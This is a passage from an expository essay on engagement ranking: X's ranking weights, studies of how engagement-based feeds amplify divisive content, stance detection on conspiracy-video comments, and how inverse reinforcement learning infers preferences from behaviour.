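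A reply doesn't even come with a label for the emotion behind it. In 2023, when X was still called Twitter, the company published part of its ranking code. According to NYU's CSMaP, a research center on social media and politics, one file gave a reply the weight of 27 retweets and a like the weight of half a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes. X published newer code in January 2026, which researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found of little use for understanding how the site works. On August 13, X added the weights it uses in practice. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them:

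| Action X predicts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

These weights apply to the probability that a particular user will take each action, so a post doesn't lose 234 points whenever somebody reports it. Antipov says the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports need a large weight to have any influence.

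Suppose the woman with the rebuttal follows the group's account so that she can answer it quickly. X's model estimates a 1 percent chance that she will like its latest post, a 20 percent chance that she will reply, a 10 percent chance that she will quote it and a 0.5 percent chance that she will press "not interested". After weighting, these add up to 0.005 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.216, or about 1.29. For a friend's holiday photograph, the same four chances are 30, 5, 1 and 0.1 percent, and the total is 0.41. The group's post ranks higher, although she is 30 times as likely to like the photograph.

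X also adjusts scores in ways that can change this order. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to the code, describes a bonus for original posts between people who follow each other, which raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20. With the bonus, the photograph would score 1.16. If the woman didn't follow the group, X would also multiply its post's score by 0.75, reducing it to 0.97, and the photograph would come first.

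Both adjustments favor people she knows, regardless of what she says to them, so two friends in a bitter argument get the same bonus as two friends planning a trip. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had announced a change favoring such friends in July. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) reports that Bier said leaving out data about them had made the reply section feel like a "battleground" with strangers.

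The negative signals are useful to someone who wants to see less of a subject. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight that the 2023 formula gave them, because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. But all four express a wish to avoid or remove something, which is different from disagreeing with it. The woman with the rebuttal wants to see the group's next post, so she has no reason to press "not interested". The chance of her pressing it would have to reach about 3.5 percent to cancel out her expected replies and quotations.

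X has continued to adjust the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of the code in early December 2026, Mick reports that a like now counts for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72. X also labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to these posts add nothing to their scores. Mick could not confirm that the last switch needed to activate this rule was on. Another rule, which X calls "negativity" and has not turned on, would cut the scores of strangers' posts that get more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. Either rule might catch some posts designed to provoke, but neither distinguishes hostile replies from friendly ones.

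IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. More careful measures of attention like these wouldn't distinguish opposition from endorsement, because someone preparing a rebuttal will probably read every word.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether ranking by engagement gave people the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, because a user who follows angry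 people will see angry tweets under any system.

Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order, without knowing which set each tweet came from. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

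The results are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the algorithm's average tweet was angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. The main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological tweets were these:

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
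|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). They also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would leave people happier but less angry, since a company wants its users to come back.

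Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with the chronological timeline. By that measure the algorithm was clearly better, but by what people said they wanted, it was barely better overall and worse on politics. The overall difference was 0.06 SD, which means the average tweet from the algorithm would score higher than only about 52 percent of the chronological ones.

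The audit is strong evidence that ranking by engagement promotes political tweets people would rather not see. It is weaker evidence about critical engagement, because Milli and colleagues didn't examine why participants had responded to earlier tweets. A user's feed may fill with angry tweets because she argues with them, shares the anger, or can't help reading them.

### A timeline built from stated preferences

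Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on participants' answers. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. They picked the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty she had rated, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and it made people happier.

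But hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side were removed, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Likewise, the timeline was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Compared with Twitter's timeline, it didn't significantly change how people felt about either side.

People who say they don't want hostile tweets may therefore mean that they don't want to be the target of hostility. The result also differs from the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and colleagues described, where a bias toward people's own racial or religious group disappeared when they were asked what they wanted to see. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice, whereas the bias on Facebook came from quick reactions.

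The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side.

Milli and colleagues name several other limitations. They examined each timeline at one moment, so they could not measure lasting effects. The algorithm also influences whom people follow and what they post, so the chronological timeline already contained some of its effects. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent) and more often Democrats (56 percent, compared with 43 percent). They rated tweets one at a time, whereas Twitter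 users would scroll past many of them, and they may have grown tired of answering. Their politics may also have affected how they judged a tweet's tone, although ratings by the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

### Changing the number of hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X before the 2024 US election that changed what people saw in daily life, whereas the audit only compared timelines. The 1,256 participants who completed it were Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged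 posts that expressed at least four. In the first three days, when the researchers changed nothing, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants, who then saw 91 percent fewer of them than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts to other participants' feeds, increasing their exposure by 23 percent compared with a separate control group. Short surveys in the feed asked people how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100:

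| Change in the feed | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.05 | −3.68 |
| More hostile posts | +5.13 | +4.38 |

Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt, and the effects on anger and sadness did not show up in a survey after the experiment. In that survey, feelings toward the other party were still 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale among people who had seen fewer hostile posts, and 2.48 degrees colder among those who had seen more.

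Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, in the number of new posts and replies, or in how often people liked and reposted what they saw. A company that tracked only these figures would probably not have noticed a change that made its users angrier or calmer.

Hostility may still affect engagement. People shown more hostile posts liked 5.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 4.48 percent in their control group, and reposted 1.07 percent, compared with 0.52 percent. People shown fewer hostile posts liked and reposted less than their control group. These differences could be due to chance, but they are all in the direction one would expect if hostile posts attract engagement. The researchers had also asked everyone to use X daily, which may have hidden an effect on how often people visited. On the other hand, when the researchers compared posts directly,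 political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

The experiment also shows that anger reveals little about what a person opposes. The extension added posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. A Democrat, for example, saw more posts attacking Republicans, and was probably angry at the people being attacked rather than at the posts' authors. If she had replied, she might well have written something furious in support of the post.

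### When the commenters agree

Much heated engagement may come from supporters. In *Scalable AI-Driven Analytics for User Engagement and Stance Detection on Social Media*, Seneviratne, Ikram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 7 million comments on nearly 50,000 YouTube videos about conspiracy theories, excluding comments by the channels' owners. They used software to judge whether comments on the most prominent topics supported the theory. It classed 68 percent as supportive on general conspiracy videos and 87.4 percent on videos about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement.

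Yet the most active users' comments on QAnon videos were mostly negative in tone. The two findings are consistent, because a viewer who writes "these criminals belong in prison" is furious with the people the video accuses and agrees with its maker. A system that treated negative language as opposition would wrongly infer that she opposes the video.

The software made many errors, but a check by human readers supports the main result. They labeled 180 of 192 comments on general conspiracy videos as favorable, and 92 of 109 on QAnon videos. In the larger sample, the software mistook about 29 supporters for opponents and only 8 opponents for supporters, so it understated the support. But the labeled comments included no neutral ones, so they don't show how often the software mistook a neutral comment for a favorable one.

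The majority view among comments may also differ from the majority view among viewers. One user wrote 5,437 of the comments, while people who watched without commenting are not represented. Roughly a tenth of the comments that YouTube counted were missing, probably because of moderation, and critics' comments may have been more likely to be missing. People who oppose a video may also prefer to criticize it elsewhere.

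Other research also suggests that people often engage with material they agree with. Seneviratne and colleagues cite an earlier study of three conspiracy theories, in which videos promoting the theories drew stronger engagement from supporters. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them went looking for the material. For videos like these, a designer who knew nothing else about a commenter would be justified in guessing that she agrees. If the proportions in the larger sample held generally, the guess would be right about 94 percent of the time, though it would always be wrong about the woman with the rebuttal.

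### Detecting a writer's stance

A site would have to analyze what she wrote to recognize her. Stance detection is the task of identifying whether a text's writer is for, against or neutral toward a target, such as a person or a claim. It differs from sentiment analysis, which classifies the text's tone.

The software that Seneviratne and colleagues built first removes spam and identifies the video's topic from its transcript. It then looks for an explicit statement of agreement or disagreement in the comment. If it finds none, it combines three clues:

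- how close the comment is in meaning to the video's topic
- whether the comment supports or contradicts a short list of claims associated with the theory
- features of the language, such as negation, capital letters and heavy punctuation

The software compares each reply with the comment it answers. If the reply contradicts the comment, the software assigns it the opposite stance, so a reply that contradicts a supporter counts as opposition.

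This method is poor at finding critics. In the larger sample, it classed about 33 comments as opposing the theory, but only 4 of them did, and it missed 8 of the 12 comments that did oppose it. Its overall accuracy was 81 percent, 13 points lower than if it had classed every comment as favorable. On the QAnon videos, 28 percent of the comments it classed as opposing did so.

Sarcasm is likely to cause some errors when software classifies comments as for or against a video. Suppose a viewer comments "Of course, and they filmed the moon landing in my garage" under a video claiming that the landing was fake. The comment is close to the video's topic, has no negation and, taken literally, supports the claim. If the software classes it as favorable, it can also mistake a believer who angrily contradicts the joke for an opponent.

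Quotation causes a similar problem. A careful critic often repeats a claim before refuting it, so a long comment may consist mostly of words from the video. If the woman quotes three sentences from the group's leader and adds "He said the opposite in March", a program that measures how similar her comment is to the video will find them very similar. Only the six words she added show her stance, and understanding them requires knowing that a contradiction is embarrassing.

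A language model that reads the whole conversation should handle both cases better than a set of rules, but it may still lack context. "Brilliant as always" is praise from an admirer and mockery from a known critic, and only the writer's other comments would show which is meant. When Milli and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge tweets, it could read the text but not the pictures or linked pages, which often contain the point of a joke.

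The classification also depends on the target. Suppose the woman posts one of the group's recruitment films with the words "Every parent should watch this", meaning it as a warning. She opposes the group but wants people to see its film. A classifier that marked her as an opponent of the group would be correct, but a recommender that responded by hiding the group's posts would take away the material she needs.

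## Learning rewards from people who are also gathering information

Most people who watch a video never comment on it, so an algorithm often has only their actions to interpret. Researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for such situations, but its usual models treat each action as a step toward something the person already knows how to get. Under these models, someone who opens a door to see what is behind it appears to want whatever is in the room.

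### Two rooms and a pot of coffee

Each morning, someone in an office leaves the only pot of coffee in one of two rooms, chosen at random. Nora wants coffee but doesn't know which room it is in. Walking from her desk takes 1 point of effort to the near room and 2 to the far room, and walking between the rooms takes 2.

One morning the coffee is in the far room. Nora opens the door of the near room, looks in, walks on to the far room and pours herself a cup. She loses 3 points on this route, but would have lost only 2 by going straight to the coffee.

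An analyst who assumes that she knew where the coffee was has to explain why she gave up a point to make the detour. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, she would make the detour with a probability of 0.27 if being in the near room were worth nothing to her, and 0.73 if it were worth 2 points. Each morning she makes the detour therefore multiplies the odds that she likes the room by 2.72. After five such mornings, an analyst who began with even odds would be 99.3 percent sure that she likes it.

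Now suppose the analyst allows for Nora not knowing which room the coffee is in. If she tries the near room first, she spends 1 point when the coffee is there and 3 when it isn't, or 2 on average. If she tries the far room first, she spends 2 or 4, or 3 on average. Trying the near room first saves her 1 point on average, so the softmax rule gives her a 0.73 chance of doing so even if she has no interest in the room. The other analyst got the same probability by assuming she liked the room, so no number of such mornings could show which analyst was right.

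The office then fits glass doors, so Nora can see the coffee from her desk. If she had only been looking for coffee, she should now go straight to the far room on 73 percent of the mornings when the coffee is there. If she likes the near room, perhaps for its sofa, she still has a reason to visit it and should go straight to the far room on only 27 percent of those mornings. Each of these mornings shifts the odds by a factor of 2.72 toward one explanation or the other.

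Even if the detours stop, the analyst learns only that Nora wanted to see into the room rather than be in it. She might have been checking whether a colleague had arrived, which she can now do from her desk.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

IRL usually models a person's situation as a Markov decision process, in which she always knows the current state of the world. The process consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount rate, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), she is uncertain about the current state. She has a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever she observes something.

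In these terms, opening a door is an action that changes Nora's belief. She starts with a probability of 0.5 that the coffee is in the far room, and becomes certain when she finds the near room empty. No special reward for looking is necessary in the model, because the information already helps her get coffee with less walking.

The observer then infers beliefs and rewards together, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

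P(beliefs and rewards | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs and rewards) × P(beliefs and rewards)

For Nora, consider two possible beliefs and two possible rewards. The table gives the probability that she tries the near room first when the coffee is in the far one:

| What she believes | The near room is worth nothing to her | Being in the near room is worth 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee is in the far room | 0.27 | 0.73 |
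| Either room is equally likely | 0.73 | 0.88 |

An observer who starts by treating the four combinations as equally likely will be 78 percent sure, after five detours, that Nora likes the near room. That is more cautious than 99.3 percent but still favors liking, because a person with both reasons is the most likely to make the detour every time. If Nora then goes straight to the far room on five mornings with glass doors, the probability that she likes the near room drops to 2 percent.

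Cognitive scientists use similar models to explain how people understand each other. Rawat and Rust describe work by Chris Baker and colleagues that treats people as POMDP planners whose beliefs may be false. The economists' version of the softmax rule, by contrast, assumes that the person sees more than the analyst. In Nora's case the analyst sees more, because the record includes the location of the coffee, which she didn't know when she set out.

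### Ignorant and inconsistent diners

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled mistaken beliefs together with temptation, which can also make behavior a misleading guide to preferences. In their model, a person may divide the value of a later reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the $100 becomes available. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does and may plan around it.

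The observer considers combinations of what a person likes, what she believes, how she discounts future rewards and how random her choices are, and calculates how well each combination explains her route. Evans and colleagues applied this method to imaginary diners in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store.

A diner takes a long route to a café, although a shorter street leads there past a donut store. She may be avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that, and then settled for the café. What we can infer from her route depends on what she believed. If she knew the noodle shop was closed, her route is no evidence that she likes noodles. If she was confident it was open, the best explanation is that she likes noodles a lot, and the shop may be her favorite restaurant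 even though she was never observed eating there.

Evans and colleagues tested whether such inferences were reasonable by asking people to make them. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the diners knew the area and saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. When a diner took the short street and ended up in the donut store, participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation. When a diner took the long way round, they favored avoiding temptation. In a second experiment, 71 people explained the routes in their own words without this background. Both they and the model favored mistaken beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. One participant wrote of a diner who passed up a nearer donut store, "He did not know there was a closer location".

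In a third experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose the donut store twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, because the one visit there had involved a detour to avoid temptation. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Fifty-four percent of participants thought the diner preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

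Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences are intuitive, but it can't show they are correct, because imaginary diners have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

A detour can also come from poor planning. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modeled people who plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. In one of their examples, a player who wants a blue gem has to turn back for the key to a second locked door. The player could see the whole layout but hadn't thought far enough ahead. Their algorithm inferred goals from such routes more accurately than a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation.

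Nora, too, might know that the coffee is in the far room but set off toward the near one before thinking. Glass doors wouldn't necessarily prevent that, so if her detours continued after the office installed them, the analyst still couldn't be sure that she liked the near room.

### Inverse active sensing

A doctor who orders a biopsy wants the information, not the biopsy itself. But her choice of tests can reveal other priorities, such as how much worse she considers a missed cancer than a false alarm. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) presents a method for inferring such priorities from these choices.

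In their model, a doctor orders one test after another and then commits to a diagnosis. At any point a medical emergency may end the process, with a probability that depends on both the disease and the test. The doctor tries to keep the following loss low:

loss = (accuracy weight, if the diagnosis is wrong) + (deadline weight, if an emergency comes first) + (test weight × cost, added up over all tests)

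The accuracy and deadline weights can differ between diseases, and the test weight can differ between tests.

Suppose a doctor checking patients before surgery gives a weight of 0.75 to missing a heart condition and 0.25 to a false alarm, and that emergencies are too rare to matter. One patient has a 30 percent chance of the condition. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 if she clears him for surgery and 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 if she reports the condition. With no further tests available, she will report the condition even though he probably doesn't have it. An observer could infer that she considers a miss at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

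Her use of tests shows how much she minds ordering them. Suppose a test is always right, and she orders it for the patient with the 30 percent chance but not for one with a 5 percent chance. She clears the second patient, at an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.75, or 0.0375. The weighted cost of the test must therefore lie between 0.0375 and 0.175.

Real tests make mistakes and real doctors are inconsistent, so Jarrett and van der Schaar work with probabilities. For each candidate set of weights, they calculate the best strategy and use the softmax rule to find how likely the doctor was to make each recorded choice, given what she had learned by then. The absence of an emergency is also evidence, because a disease that often causes early emergencies becomes less likely with each uneventful step. They multiply the probabilities of all the choices together, then multiply the result by the prior probability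 of the weights. There are too many sets of weights to try them all, so a sampling program moves at random from one set to a neighboring one, favoring those that fit better, and produces a range of plausible weights.

Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on simulated doctors. They generated 300 cases using accuracy weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the method's most probable weights matched these. In another simulation, one hospital favored one of two tests for the same disease, and comparing 300 of its cases with 1,000 from other hospitals revealed the bias. In a third, the doctor looked only one step ahead. The method interpreted her choices as if she had planned perfectly, and found that she was in effect treating one condition as more important to catch than another.

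No real doctors took part. The method requires the observer to know how accurate each test is and how common each disease is. Jarrett and van der Schaar don't claim that doctors make these calculations. The weights describe the priorities implied by a doctor's behavior, so a low weight on a test could mean that patients find it comfortable or that somebody pays her to order it.

The worried sister is in much the same position as the doctor. She wants to judge correctly whether her brother is in danger, she has to decide what to say before she sees him next week, and each film is an unpleasant hour to sit through. A model with weights for accuracy, deadlines and the burden of gathering information would treat an evening of viewing as something she puts up with to learn more, rather than something she enjoys. But the method starts from a list of possible diagnoses, and the operators of a video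 site couldn't write the equivalent list without knowing why she was watching.

Rawat and Rust describe a related method that William Hoiles and colleagues applied to comments on YouTube. It assumes that attention takes effort, and uses people's choices to estimate both what they want and how much effort it takes them to find things out.

### People who are still learning what they like

Nora at least knows that she wants coffee, but people often can't tell how much they will like something until they try it. When they try it, they gather information about their own tastes.

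Suppose lunch at Nora's usual café is worth 5 points. A new café opens, and she thinks a lunch there is equally likely to be worth 3 points or 6. That averages 4.5, so if she had one lunch left before moving away, she would go to the usual place. With ten lunches left, the usual café would give her 50 points. If she tries the new one first, half the time she will find it is worth 6 and keep going there, for a total of 60. Otherwise she will get 3 points once and 5 points nine times, for a total of 48. The average is 54, so she should try the new café even though she expects to like it less.

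An observer who assumed she already knew both cafés would take her first visit to the new one as a sign she preferred it. Her second visit is much better evidence, because she would go back only if she had liked it.

This is a simple case of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Rawat and Rust point out that a model of such choices has to track the person's changing beliefs about the rewards. They explain that Q-learning, a common method by which programs learn from trial and error, works only if the program keeps trying actions that currently look inferior. Under one common rule, it does this at random with a small probability, ε. Suppose ε starts at 20 percent and shrinks toward zero. A softmax model fitted to the program's early choices would suggest very weak preferences, and one fitted to its later choices would suggest strong ones, although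 its reward function never changed.

In the café example, return visits show that Nora likes the café because she learns all she wanted to know from one lunch. Return visits show much less about the sister because her answers soon go out of date.

### What unlimited data would leave open

A reward function is identifiable if an observer could single it out with enough data of the kind available. Nora's reward isn't identifiable from her detours alone, because liking and ignorance predict them equally well.

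Rawat and Rust show how easily this happens. An analyst can always fit a record perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Nora, trying the near room first would get a reward of log 0.73, or −0.31, and going straight to the far room would get log 0.27, or −1.31. The softmax rule then reproduces her choices exactly. But these rewards reflect her uncertainty about the coffee, so they predict the same detours even after the office fits glass doors.

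Economists usually deal with the problem by adding assumptions. One option is to fix the reward of some action in advance and estimate the others relative to it. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Peter Lee and colleagues of serialized fiction readers, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers set the reward for quitting at zero, which let them distinguish between what readers got from the current episode and what they expected from later ones. If the fixed reward is wrong, however, the model can fit the behavior perfectly and still get the other rewards wrong.

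Analysts can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and used the direction of players' serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

Researchers often assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that many newer machine-learning methods depend on this assumption without stating it. These "model-free" methods use records of what followed each action and never estimate what people expected. Suppose a woman opens a video because she wrongly expects it to explain who leads the group. A model-free method would instead attribute her choice to the reward of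 watching what the video actually contains.

### Unknown irrationality

The problem gets worse if the observer doesn't know how rational a person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

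When several explanations fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They show that these absurd accounts of someone like Nora are among the simplest available:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward.
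- Her only reward is for doing exactly what she does at each moment, and she always takes the most rewarding action.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the worst action.

Each of these accounts needs little more than a description of her behavior, while a sensible account would also have to describe her biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

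Preferring simpler accounts also doesn't rule out the opposite of a sensible one. Suppose the sensible account is that Nora likes coffee and is fairly good at getting what she wants. The opposite account, that she hates coffee and is fairly good at getting what she doesn't want, is about as simple and predicts the same behavior, but an assistant designed around it would hide the coffee from her. Glass doors don't help, because under the opposite account she would also go straight to the coffee once she could see it.

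These results depend on a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann give a less formal argument for their conjecture that a sensible account must be more complicated than the absurd ones. Even if the conjecture were false, an observer still couldn't use simplicity to determine whether Nora loves coffee or hates it.

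### Small errors in the assumptions

An observer who does assume a particular planner may assume the wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are harmless when data are unlimited. If the observer assumes that people always choose the best action, none are. If the observer assumes the softmax rule, some are. An observer who gets β wrong will still rank all of the person's possible strategies correctly. One who is wrong about how the person's choices vary will at least identify the best strategy, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other and sometimes takes each of the rest.

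None of the standard models is robust to mistakes about the discount rate or about where actions lead. The analyst who assumed that Nora knew the coffee's location made the second kind of mistake, because as far as Nora knew, the near room had coffee half the time.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, as they had presumed in their earlier paper that it would. Large rewards can cancel out at one discount rate but not at a slightly different one. Suppose an observer assumes a discount rate of 0.99, so that a reward one step later is worth 99 percent as much. Giving Nora 990 points for entering the near room and taking away 1,000 when she leaves on the next step would then make no difference to her choices, so the observer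 can't tell whether such rewards exist. If the true rate is 0.98, the 1,000 points are worth only 980 when she enters, and the two rewards add up to a bonus of 10 points for visiting the room.

The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all strategies the same way. Any error in the discount rate or in where actions lead, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, which means the two functions have almost nothing in common. Small errors in the record of behavior can be as damaging, because under the softmax rule very different reward functions may produce almost identical behavior.

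These worst cases don't show that typical errors are large. IRL has worked well for predicting drivers' routes, and anyone who knows offices could rule out a reward of 990 points for opening a door. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may help, provided that the true one is still included. If a video site considered only rewards based on how much people enjoy a video, it would exclude the sister's true reward.

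### Adding what behavior lacks

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Behavior and simplicity can't account for this agreement, so Armstrong and Mindermann reason that people must share further assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that people rarely hate what they cross a building to get, which is enough to dismiss the hypothesis that Nora hates coffee. No observer could confirm this assumption by watching Nora, because she would behave the same way whether she liked coffee or hated it. Ideas about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so somebody has to decide whose assumptions to use.

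An observer who assumes that a person is roughly sensible can learn more about her rewards by watching her in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify a person's rewards, up to a constant, from her behavior in two environments if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

Suppose builders block the corridor between Nora's two rooms, so walking between them costs 4 points instead of 2. If she doesn't know where the coffee is, trying the near room first costs 1 or 5 points, an average of 3, and trying the far room first costs 2 or 6, an average of 4. Trying the near room first still saves her a point on average, so the probability that she does so stays at 0.73. If she knows the coffee is in the far room but likes the near one, the detour costs 3 extra points and gives her 2 points of pleasure, so the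 probability falls to 0.27. The observer can therefore separate the two explanations without changing what Nora knows, but only if the costs are right. If the blocked corridor added 1 point instead of 2, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.5, and the observer would need more mornings to tell the explanations apart.

Changing what Nora knows requires a less precise estimate of how much a detour inconveniences her. Suppose the office posts a note saying that the coffee is in the far room. However inconvenient a detour is, she should make fewer of them if she was only making them because she didn't know where the coffee was, and about as many as before if she likes the near room. The office also needs to randomly choose some mornings without the note for comparison, as in the test of whether an answer ends curiosity.

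An analyst can sometimes predict behavior without identifying the whole reward function, because Rawat and Rust report that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. If the office moved the pot permanently to Nora's desk and told her, both ignorance and a liking for the near room would predict that she stops visiting the far one. The two explanations give different predictions about whether she would still visit the near room, so an office manager who wanted to close that room would need the note or the glass doors first.

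## Signals in engagement data that separate the motives

An office can post a note to find out why Nora makes her detours, but a video site usually can't run the same test because it doesn't know what question a viewer is trying to answer. It does record what the viewer did with each video, including whether they finished it, saved it, shared it, commented on it or came back to the subject. Each of these signals fits several motives, but the motives should produce different combinations of signals.

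### What each motive predicts

In the table below, "wanting" means the viewer likes the material and would like more. E marks entries with at least some evidence, and C marks conjectures.

| Signal | Wanting | Curiosity | Vigilance | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Usually finishes (E) | Finishes more than usual (E), but may stop at the answer (C) | Finishes if she can bear to (C) | Finishes if she is preparing a reply (C) |
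| Saving | Often saves (E) | Rarely saves (C) | Saves advice and proof (C) | Saves claims to check (C) |
| Sharing | Shares with approval (E) | Rarely shares (E) | Sends warnings to people at risk (C) | Shares with criticism attached (C) |
| Comment tone | Agrees with the maker, but may be furious with others (E) | Asks questions (C) | Asks for help or reassurance (C) | Mocks, attacks or corrects (C) |
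| Return | Comes back for similar videos (E) | Loses interest with time (E) or with an answer (C) | Comes back when the situation may have changed (E) | Comes back when there is something new to oppose (C) |

Most of the evidence is about whether people want the content. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of thousands of users of a Chinese website for software developers. Sixty-nine percent said they fully explored videos that interested them, and 64 percent said they liked, commented on, shared or saved them. Eighty-eight percent agreed that skimming a video or speeding through it meant they weren't really interested. These are self-reports, and developers may not be typical viewers.

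Studies described earlier support several other entries. The streaming experiment with a curiosity score supports the entry on completion, the puzzle experiment with a day's delay supports the one on fading interest, and the British investors' logins support the one on vigilance and return. However, the ostrich effect among American investors shows that worried people don't always come back.

The best evidence on sharing comes from an imitation social media feed. In *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) showed 628 Americans 120 posts each and measured how long each post stayed on the screen, minus the time that person typically needed to press the like and share buttons. Other people rated the posts, and the researchers condensed the ratings into two scores. The credibility score was high for posts that seemed true, informative and familiar,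 and the sensationalism score was high for surprising and provocative ones.

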